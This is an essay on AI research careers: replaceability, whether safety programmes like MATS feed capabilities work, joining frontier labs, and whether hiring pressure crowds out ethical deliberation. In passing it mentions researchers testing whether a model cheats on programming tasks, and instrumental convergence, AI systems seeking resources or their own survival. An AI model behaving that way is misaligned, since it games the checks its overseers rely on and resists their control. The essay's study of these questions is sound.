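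Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can replace collaborators. In January 2026 an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and by the end of June a public list recorded dozens of open problems that AI had fully solved. Much AI safety research also takes place entirely on computers, so it should be easier to automate than laboratory biology. Anthropic's *Vibe physics* suggests that models may need something like graduate school before they can do science from start to finish. If they do, students will compete with them for supervisors' time as well as for work.

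Automation's effect on the supply of senior researchers depends on how people learn judgement. Fourie warns that if they learn it by doing the work, automation could leave fewer people able to lead. In the invented field, suppose AI tools let each senior train three juniors instead of two, but the share of juniors who become senior falls from 40 to 25 percent because they get less practice. The field then has 50 percent more juniors, but the number of seniors grows by just under 9 percent a year instead of 10.

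## Does it matter who takes the job?

A researcher with doubts about a job may decide that turning it down would change nothing, because the next candidate would take it. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do much the same work if she declined.

Someone who takes a job can have two separate effects. She may increase the total amount of work done, because the field has gained a person, and she may do the work better, worse or more carefully than whoever would otherwise have had the job. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) uses the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If other surgeons would have performed 90 of them equally well, the surgeon has saved ten lives by taking the job.

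### How many extra jobs one extra worker creates

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) explains how to estimate the first effect using supply and demand. When one more person is willing to work in a field, pay falls very slightly, so employers create some jobs and some existing workers leave for other fields.

Suppose that when pay falls by 1 percent, employers want d percent more workers and s percent of the workers leave. Economists call d and s the elasticities of demand and supply. If a field has L workers and pay falls by a fraction x, employers add L × d × x jobs and L × s × x workers leave. The newcomer must fill either a new job or one that somebody left, so

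L × d × x + L × s × x = 1

The first term is the number of extra jobs. Dividing it by the whole left-hand side gives

extra jobs = d / (d + s)

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers earning $300,000 each, with d = 1 and s = 2, one extra researcher lowers pay by $100. On average, employers create a third of a job and two thirds of a person leaves. If 30 people joined the field, it would grow by about 10, and about 20 others would go elsewhere.

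| | d | s | Extra jobs per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of places is fixed | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Workers respond more than employers | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Both respond equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Employers respond more than workers | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Economists rarely have good estimates of d and s for a single occupation. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs for ordinary competitive markets.

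### An applicant, an engineer and a leading researcher

When an applicant accepts a PhD place at a crowded department, the total number of PhD students barely changes, because funding and supervisors' time limit the number of places. If she declines, the department can usually admit someone else. When the queue is long, the next applicant is also likely to be nearly as good, so it usually makes little difference which of them takes the place.

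A junior engineer's effect is harder to estimate. Many people have the skills and can easily move between software companies, so s is high and the formula gives less than half an added job. But the formula assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job at that pay has one, and frontier companies turn away many applicants. One more good applicant adds nothing if a company has a fixed budget for 50 engineers, but adds a whole job if it hires everyone who passes its tests. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that high salaries and fast hiring point to a shortage of talent, in which case more good applicants would mean more work done.

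A leading researcher adds close to one whole job, because her employer would probably have hired both her and any equally good rival. The number of applicants hardly matters. If 1,000 people apply and only two can do the work, another 9,000 who can't won't make either of the two easier to replace. A company that offers someone tens of millions of dollars evidently doesn't expect the next applicant to do as well.

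### Empty posts, displaced people and complicity

Even when a job has many applicants, the employer may not fill it. 80,000 Hours gave replaceability less weight after 2015 partly because employers often leave a skilled job empty if their preferred candidate declines. Other employers hire someone weaker, so the work is done less well. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than her replacement, which is a reason to decline if the work is harmful.

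The effect of taking a job also depends on what the displaced person does next. Suppose Maya takes a safety job that would otherwise have gone to Tom. If Tom then fills a safety post that would have stayed empty, the field gains one researcher, even if Maya is no better than Tom. If he joins a capabilities team instead, the gain shrinks or disappears. The same reasoning can make a harmful job look good, because whoever takes it might push a rival into safety work. Nobody can trace these effects very far, and 80,000 Hours considers replaceability too hard to model to give it much weight in most decisions.

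A moral objection also applies, whatever the correct estimates are. Suppose ten qualified people want a post doing harmful work. Each can truthfully say that the work would go ahead without her. If that were a full excuse, nobody would be to blame for the harm that one of them did. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences can reply that an applicant who declined would lose a salary and protect no one. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing such work anyway.

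The two views conflict most sharply when the number of places is fixed and the candidates are equally good. In other cases, taking a harmful job usually adds to the harm, so both views give a reason not to take it. In his comment, Todd similarly rejected the idea that replaceability reduces the net impact of a harmful career to zero.

### Does safety training supply capabilities researchers?

Training people for safety work can also increase the supply of capabilities researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS accepted this as a "real and important" concern in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023).

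Safety and capabilities researchers need much of the same technical training. A safety researcher who wants to find out whether a model cheats on programming tasks has to write the tasks, run the model on thousands of them, and work out why its score changed. A capabilities team needs the same skills to raise the model's score. The two fields also share methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

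Readers of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued about how many people move from safety to capabilities work. One reader calculated from the 2024 MATS alumni survey that, excluding independent researchers, three alumni had gone into capabilities for every 100 in safety. About 35 respondents had alignment jobs or internships, so the ratio is based on roughly one person in capabilities.

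A commenter from MATS gave a less favourable figure from its career records, with eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* puts the share of alumni in safety or security at about 80 percent. At that ratio, about 10 percent would be in capabilities, or about 45 of the programme's first 446 fellows. Some of them would have gone into capabilities even without MATS.

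One defence of MATS is that capabilities research is already a much larger field, so each extra person matters less there. A commenter gives an invented example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. Even if a programme sent 500 people to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is a sensible measure if a fixed amount of capabilities work remains before AI becomes dangerous. If E researcher-years of that work remain, C capabilities researchers will finish it in E / C years. In that time, S safety researchers will do S × E / C researcher-years of safety work. Because E is fixed, this total depends only on S / C. On these assumptions, a programme that sends eight people into safety for each one in capabilities clearly helps.

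But this treats every researcher on a side as equally productive, and a gifted MATS graduate could speed up capabilities research far more than the average researcher does. It also assumes safety jobs only improve safety. Another commenter worried about methods that make today's models behave well enough to sell but won't work on much more capable ones. People developing them count as safety researchers, although their work may mainly help companies move faster.

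The largest possible harm, which alumni figures don't capture, is helping to create AI companies. One commenter, using a loose definition, counted DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as products of early efforts to get people working on AI risk, in which case those efforts may have done more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who blames the efforts for the companies should also credit them with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. Without it, they argued, the world would face much the same technology with less preparation. Whether they are right depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived, which is very hard to establish. A new fellowship is unlikely to have such a large effect, since capabilities research no longer needs help to attract money or people.

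### Should safety-minded people join frontier companies?

80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and governance, and advises people to avoid most others unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

Those jobs can be worth taking even if the company isn't good for the world. Someone who stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model reduces risk even if the company shouldn't have built it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, takes a similar view. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though with less confidence than he would like. He would not rule out working there even if it didn't.

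Opponents answer that safety work makes products more useful, which attracts the money for larger models. 80,000 Hours accepts that this happens but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. In advice last substantially revised in 2024, it also treats work on a model after its main training run as less likely to speed up AI. That distinction is less reliable now, because companies get major gains in ability from reinforcement learning at that stage.

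Some people would take a capabilities job for a few years to learn skills for safety work later. One adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would add only a six-thousandth to the field. That estimate is reasonable for an average author but too low for the people frontier companies most want to hire. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, and suggests looking first for a job that teaches the same skills with less risk of harm.

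People who take jobs outside safety and security need a stronger belief, that the company's success is good for the world. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic, because he thinks the company is unusually likely to test for dangers, share the evidence and support regulation. 80,000 Hours offers some support for this view, reporting that Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models safely seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

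Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, came to doubt that the company makes the world better. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that staff who believe Anthropic is safer than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. This history fits Zarkesh's explanation, but it would also fit a company that had learned that safety research needs the best models. Carlsmith, who shares part of the worry, thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race and wishes he were more confident that it would.

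Even a good company may not be the best place for one more safety researcher. It can offer her stronger models, more computing power and colleagues who work on the same problems, but she might be harder to replace at a government or non-profit. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, and says he is adding to the problem because this particular job suits him. He also rejects the view that safety-minded people should work only on restraining the companies from outside, since a pause in development is useful partly because of the safety research done during it.

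Critics also fear that employees will stop speaking out. One participant in the forum debate *Selling out to AI companies is bad* finds that unacceptable and thinks people would achieve more by adding to public pressure for regulation. Another replied that insiders gain expertise and a better platform, and that people hoping for policy jobs may censor themselves more than employees do. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' financial interests to get them to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith negotiated before joining Anthropic and needs approval only to write about his work there. A less well-known recruit might not get that freedom.

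Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Soon afterwards, in September 2026, two senior Anthropic employees publicly voiced their own concerns and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. So at least some senior staff can criticise the race in public, though that doesn't show that junior staff can, or that speaking out changes what the company does.

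Carlsmith and Coxon agree on more than their choices suggest. Carlsmith also sees a double-digit chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future, and thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else would build it anyway. This justification applies the replaceability argument to a whole company. In a statement that Revkin (2026) printed in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon urges researchers not to accept that "it's happening anyway" and argues that agreements between American companies to slow down have become more realistic.

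One applicant's decision doesn't change a fixed number of PhD places, but each company's pace depends partly on what it expects the others to do. If three companies race only because each expects the other two to continue, each is right about its rivals, but all three might stop if they could trust one another to do the same. Carlsmith would support an agreement to stop, but he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone.

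## Does hiring pressure crowd out the question of whether to do the work?

Some critics of computing suspect that competition leaves researchers too little time, or too little reason, to weigh the arguments about joining a company. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, comes closest to saying this outright in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015). He told colleagues that "introspection can't be rushed" and asked who had time for it when everyone was hurrying to publish.

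Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from several writers, it has five premises:

1. People choose their subjects and employers early, and to deadlines. Krishnamurthi's guide to PhD admissions describes these deadlines but doesn't criticise them.
2. The time people spend competing comes out of the time they would have spent deliberating. This is Rogaway's point.
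3. People with doubts leave or never enter. Smaldino and McElreath simulated the same kind of selection, with careful laboratories in place of doubtful researchers.
4. High pay, specialised skills and visas make it costly to act on doubts later, so people avoid having them. Rogaway thinks research grants affect beliefs in a similar way.
5. University seminars and independent departments, where people used to ask the question, lose staff to companies. Sanders and Schneier worry about the loss of independent critics.

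The conclusion is that the field deliberates less than it would if the competition were weaker.

The claim is that hiring pressure makes people deliberate less about whether to do the work, whatever they decide. Someone can take a job after spending a month examining the case against it, or turn one down out of vague unease with hardly any deliberation. Most surveys record what researchers believe, which is a poor guide to how hard they have thought about it.

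### An older complaint

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave a well-known description of scientists who act first and reflect later. In 1949 he and other government advisers recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Two years later, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design. Oppenheimer told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

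Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a similar complaint about AI in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed at how seriously people took it. He argued that computers should never do certain jobs, such as a judge's, even if they became able to. He also called the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

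Rogaway wrote after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how extensively governments were monitoring the world's communications. In nearly 20 years of advising computing undergraduates, Rogaway had almost never seen one choose a job for its value to society. Some candidates for teaching posts didn't seem to understand a question about the ethical responsibilities of computer scientists, and one of them explained, "I am a body without a soul."

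Rogaway mainly blames extreme optimism about technology when researchers don't ask whether to do the work. Someone who believes that new technology always makes life better has no reason to ask whether a particular technology should exist. Optimism, the attraction of a beautiful problem, and the belief that a technology is inevitable could all discourage deliberation even in a field with enough places for everyone. Competition for jobs is therefore at most one cause among several.

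### Deadlines come early, but people can change course

PhD applicants in the United States choose by an April deadline, and many in Europe commit to a project before they start, so the first premise is right about when people choose.

But early choices matter less if people can revise them. American students can change subject during their first courses, and Lu and colleagues found that computing researchers were most likely to move into AI late in their careers.

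A deadline can also make students think about the work, because a student with two offers has to compare them by a certain date and may then ask for the first time what each employer does. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, chose to study the job search because it is typically the first big ethical decision of a computing student's career.

### What hurry does to attention

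In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon proposed a general reason why people put off large questions: "Daily routine drives out planning." They predicted that someone with both routine and open-ended tasks would do the routine ones first, even if they weren't short of time overall.

A researcher with a conference deadline knows what to do next and will know when she has finished. The question of whether anyone should build the system has no deadline and no obvious end, so she can keep putting it off from one conference to the next.

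This supports the second premise better than a shortage of hours does. Forty hours spent investigating an employer is about 2 percent of a working year, and most people could find that much time for a decision that will shape several years of their lives. If they don't, they are probably putting more urgent things first.

The best-known experiment on hurry and ethics is *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973). Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some were to speak about careers for seminary graduates, and the others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom two religious men have ignored.

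An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The man was working for the experimenters and recorded who helped, without knowing what the assistant had told each student.

| What the assistant said | Students | Helped | Share |
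|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Go straight over | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Only these group sizes fit the percentages and the total of 16 helpers among 40 students that Darley and Batson report. The middle group is so large because they made a mistake in the random assignment.

The groups are very small. If hurry made no difference, a gap as large as that between the top and bottom rows would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time. If one of the five unhurried helpers had walked past instead, that figure would have been 12 percent.

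In the experiment, 53 percent of those preparing to discuss the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29 percent of the others. Darley and Batson correctly report that this difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment is also famous for finding that the topic of the talk didn't matter. But 40 people are too few to rule out an effect of that size, so the experiment can't show that thinking about ethics has no effect on what people do. A blog post, *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), also warns readers not to rely on the finding that the topic didn't matter.

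Almost all the students in a hurry later remembered the man as someone who might have needed help. Some had not seen the situation as a moral choice at the time. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson think they had felt torn between the man and the experimenter, who was also depending on them.

A student rushing to finish a paper might not notice the ethical question, or she might notice it and feel unable to let her co-authors down. But a PhD student has years to think about it, while the seminarians had minutes to react. In Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, those who imagined a rival team planned only slightly fewer checks on their work, so competition over months may have a much milder effect than being late for an appointment. The second premise is plausible, but nobody has tested it on researchers.

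### Do people with doubts leave?

If most doubters had left AI research, surveys of the people still in it should find few of them. Four recent surveys give a rough picture:

- Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 authors of AI papers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers to its main question about extinction, which 1,321 of them answered.
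- O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers in summer 2024.
- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers.
- The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

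| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | The median researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad; the mean was 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits |
| Field | 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Cybernews | Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed |

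A researcher can think the field is moving too fast without thinking it should stop. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in what seems to be the Cybernews survey favoured slowing or stopping. Yet almost half of the Cybernews sample expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

These surveys show that many researchers with doubts are still in the field. They can't show whether doubters are leaving faster than others, because each survey asked a different group different questions. Completion rates were low, at about 5 percent for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and about 10 percent for Field's. More than three quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked outside industry, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion at frontier companies.

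O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI badly, whether through malice, error or blind trust. Researchers who think the danger lies in how other people will use a system have less reason to ask whether they should build it, and this belief may discourage them from asking more than a shortage of doubters does.

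Field's results suggest that many people have opinions about catastrophic risk without knowing the main arguments. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. This may be because they hadn't come across the arguments, but they may also have been unworried to begin with and so never looked for them.

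The evidence that companies have fewer doubters than universities is weak. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, which included only about 18 people from industry, those people were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to say that safety work wastes time. Even a large gap could mean that companies attract people with fewer doubts, or that people lose their doubts after joining.

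Some people leave over their doubts, as Coxon did, while others, including Hubinger at Anthropic, have grave doubts and stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 percent or more, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*. Hardly anything is known about people who never entered the field because of their doubts, since surveys of AI researchers leave them out.

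### How students weigh ethics against a job offer

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and asked them to rank what mattered in a job. A lower number means more important:

| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
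| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Sixty-five percent of the students surveyed had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Students also answered questions about five ethical issues, such as privacy and military work. Some were concerned about an issue but had applied to a company involved in it. After seeing examples, only 55 percent of these students said they were now less likely to apply.

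About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their minds said salary and prestige mattered more. Others thought every large company did such things, or that someone else would do the job anyway. One student said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

Canadians more often wrote about being desperate for any job, and Americans about the rewards of a good one, which is a different pressure. A graduate with a single offer may have to accept it despite ethical doubts, but a leading researcher with five offers can reject the four employers she trusts least. Competition between companies to hire her therefore makes it easier for her to refuse any one of them.

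Leaving industry altogether would cost her much more. In the data from Akcigit and colleagues, academics who joined industry earned 63 percent more than similar academics who moved between universities. Someone who reversed that move and lost the whole premium would take a pay cut of about 39 percent. But a few years of very high pay could leave her with enough savings to quit.

Foreign researchers have less freedom to leave a job. Someone in the United States on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change visa status or leave the country. More than two thirds of new students in American and Canadian computing PhD programmes come from abroad, so many future researchers could face this problem.

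Acting on doubts can clearly require a large sacrifice, but it is less clear that this stops people from having doubts. Abdalla and colleagues classified 18 percent of the students they surveyed as explaining away moral problems, for example by playing down the harm. But the students gave these explanations after the survey had raised the issue, so they may have invented some of them on the spot. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers, and few of the jobs would have been in AI research.

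The students also underestimated one another's concern. Thirty percent were concerned about their work having military uses, but the students guessed that only 17 percent of the field was. Twenty-two percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but the students guessed 1 percent. People who think they are alone in their doubts have good reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes others feel alone too. A student who helped with the research asked to remain anonymous for fear of harming their career.

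This could reduce deliberation even if each student privately has plenty of doubts. It could happen without any competition for jobs, though competition would make it worse by giving candidates more reason to seem agreeable.

### Did universities ask the question?

The fifth premise depends on universities having once encouraged deliberation. An opinion piece in Communications of the ACM gives them the leading role in opposing the "wrong kind of AI", because their purpose is to seek knowledge for society's benefit. Another, *Computing is indeed a discipline in crisis*, describes AI researchers as deeply worried about their field's direction but unable to change it, because Silicon Valley's money determines it.

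That second article relies on the survey by Grace and colleagues, which consisted mostly of forecasting questions and so is weak evidence that researchers feel powerless. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is more relevant. Most of its respondents agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

AI companies are hiring some of the professors who could resist this pressure, and those who keep a university post may still have little time to do so. Milanfar argues in *The Prestige Flywheel* that students of celebrity AI professors compete for their adviser's very limited attention, and that universities won't insist on "one-job" rules because these professors bring in money.

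Data & Society describes the PhD as a slow apprenticeship in which students learn to recognise a good question. A busy adviser has less time to teach this. But a question can be good for advancing the field and still be one that nobody should pursue, and it isn't obvious that advisers ever taught students to recognise such questions.

Almost all of the universities that Abdalla and colleagues checked taught some computing ethics, and 56 percent required a separate course. But when they read ethics syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents, they found only one that explicitly treated students as people who would have moral responsibilities at work. Most courses apparently didn't ask students to apply ethics to their own choice of employer.

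Universities also depend on funders who have their own aims. Rogaway counted papers at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, that acknowledged external US funding. Fewer than 15 percent of these papers acknowledged Department of Defense money from 2000 to 2010, but 65 percent did from 2012 to 2015. A professor who relies on military grants may be no freer to question a project than a company employee. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns that rich universities could try to match industry salaries with money from the same billionaires who back the technology companies.

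Although universities have lost people to AI companies, they may not have lost much deliberation about whether to do the work. Some of that deliberation may have moved to the companies, since the professors now working there include philosophers. But unless they are only on leave, these professors no longer have tenure to protect them if they reach an unwelcome answer.

### Other explanations

Competition for jobs can't explain why physicists built the atomic bomb without more debate. Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and almost nobody else left for that reason. But the project offers some support for the idea that urgency crowds out reflection. At the Chicago laboratory, which had largely finished its part of the work, a committee under James Franck urged the government in June 1945 not to use the bomb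 on Japan without warning. Organised opposition was more limited at Los Alamos, where scientists were rushing to finish the weapon. The laboratories differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Cases like this show that even without hiring pressure, a field can fail to ask whether it should do the work, though hiring pressure may still matter. But if optimism or a war already keeps nearly everyone from asking, competition for researchers can do little to reduce deliberation further.

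Another objection is that many people at AI companies have thought hard about their work and decided to do it. Carlsmith is a clear example. Yeni Akit reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, says senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make things worse. The researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that any company could stop on its own. People on both sides have clearly considered the question, but we can infer little from them about whether a new graduate with ten days to answer an offer has done the same.

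Some people may also stop deliberating once they reach a convenient answer. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and those who did were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But a person could also conclude that artificial general intelligence is inevitable after long thought, or believe it because she already wants it to happen.

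Perhaps researchers needn't decide, because the pace of AI is a matter for governments. This view has public support. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, and eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping it under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the security specialists surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would accept for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey.

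In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent of likely voters in one poll supported it. Only a government could impose such a halt on every company at once, so it makes sense to leave the overall pace to governments.

Even a strict law would leave researchers with many legal projects to choose between, and officials depend on researchers to tell them what a system can do. Two thirds of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that researchers in the same survey wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". If researchers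 leave the decision to governments and consult the public only once a system exists, a project can begin without anyone asking whether it should.

Money has also created jobs in AI safety, and most of the full-time ones would not exist if AI had stayed a small academic subject. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000, and the number who seriously ask whether its work should go ahead grows from 100 to 500. Five times as many people are asking the question, but their share of the field has halved. Which figure matters more depends on whether a few specialists can influence what everyone else does.

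Most safety jobs also involve making systems safer rather than asking whether to build them. Most of the safety papers in Silva's count were about interpretability, attacking models to find weaknesses, or alignment training, none of which requires a researcher to ask whether anyone should build the next model.

### How to test the argument

The evidence supports the claims that people make important choices early and under deadlines, and that doubts are hard to act on, at least for people who have only one offer or need a visa. It is still unknown whether competition makes people deliberate less, whether people with doubts leave sooner than others, and whether the loss of professors makes students less likely to ask if they should do the work.

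A good study would recruit a few thousand people before they applied for PhD places or AI jobs, and follow them for several years wherever they went. To measure deliberation by what people do, interviewers could ask participants how many hours they spent learning about the effects of the work, whether they talked to anyone who opposed it, and what would change their minds. They could also ask each participant for the best argument against their own choice, and have judges grade the answer without knowing what the participant chose.

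The study would also have to separate people who change their minds from people who come and go. If D is the share of the field with doubts, its change over a period is

change in D = (s₁ − s₀) + e × (n − s₁) + x × (s₀ − l)

Among people who stay, s₀ is the share with doubts at the start and s₁ is the share with doubts at the end. The share with doubts is n among newcomers and l among leavers. Newcomers make up a fraction e of the final group, and leavers make up a fraction x of the original group.

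In the earlier example of a field of 100 people, the share with doubts fell from 40 to 32 percent because 10 doubters and 2 others left and employers hired 2 doubters and 10 others. Under the formula, departures account for 5.9 percentage points of that fall, arrivals for 2.1 and changes of mind for none. An ordinary survey would show only the total fall of 8 points.

Employers or fellowships could test the effect of hurry directly by randomly giving some successful applicants one week to answer an offer and others four weeks. If 30 percent of the one-week group seriously considered refusing because of the nature of the work, the study would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 40 percent in the four-week group. If extra time changed neither how many people considered refusing nor how well they reasoned, short deadlines would be a poor explanation for any lack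 of deliberation. The experiment would not show whether years of competing for papers and jobs affect deliberation.

To study what people risk by doubting whether to do the work, researchers could compare foreign staff shortly before and after they receive permanent residence, which makes it easier to resign. They could also compare students in departments that lost a professor to a company with students in similar departments where a professor received an offer but stayed, to see whether the two groups came to deliberate differently.

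Regular interviews about deliberation would prompt some people to deliberate, so the study would need another randomly chosen group that the researchers interview only once, at the end.

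## What scarce researchers can demand

Competition for researchers may discourage them from asking whether they should do the work. But it could also give more power to those who still ask, because a company has reason to listen to the objections of someone it can't easily replace.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously from people who could easily leave, though those people may not bother to complain.

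Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which lost freight to lorries for years without improving. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries first, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain.

A simple inequality shows why scarcity matters. A company that cares only about money should give in to a group of employees when

n × p × L > C

Here n is the number of employees who threaten to leave, p is the chance that each will leave, L is the cost of losing one of them, and C is the cost of doing what they ask. Suppose 100 employees want a company to postpone a product, and the delay would cost the company $50 million.

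| Cost of losing each employee | Chance of leaving needed for the company to give in |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | Impossible, since losing all 100 would cost only $20 million |
| $2 million | More than 25% |
| $10 million | More than 5% |

Junior staff who are cheap to replace therefore have little power unless senior colleagues join them. The formula understates the power of a large group, because a team that loses half its members at once may be unable to function.

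Researchers who leave a company can also weaken the critics who remain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, estimated that August that about 16 people there were working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. This is one critic's estimate. Some of those who left continued the same research at Anthropic, but none of them could still object at OpenAI's meetings.

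Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organisation is less of an escape when what it does affects everyone. A customer who switches from trains to lorries no longer suffers from bad service, but a researcher who resigns because she fears a catastrophe would still be exposed to it. She has a reason to stay and argue, and may stay too long. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Each could believe that he was still doing some good, while his colleagues learned to expect his objections and ignore them.

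### From Project Maven to OpenAI's board

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department use AI to analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. After the press revealed this in March 2018, about 4,000 employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

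The employees directly challenged whether Google should do the work, and they won. But Google's managers had told them the contract was worth only $9 million, so giving in cost the company little, even if it had hoped for much larger deals later. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion cloud contract that it and Amazon had with the Israeli government. The following month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August some of them told *Time* that they had received no meaningful response. Many DeepMind researchers could have found another job within weeks, but they hadn't publicly threatened to leave. Scarcity alone evidently wasn't enough to get the company to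 meet their demand.

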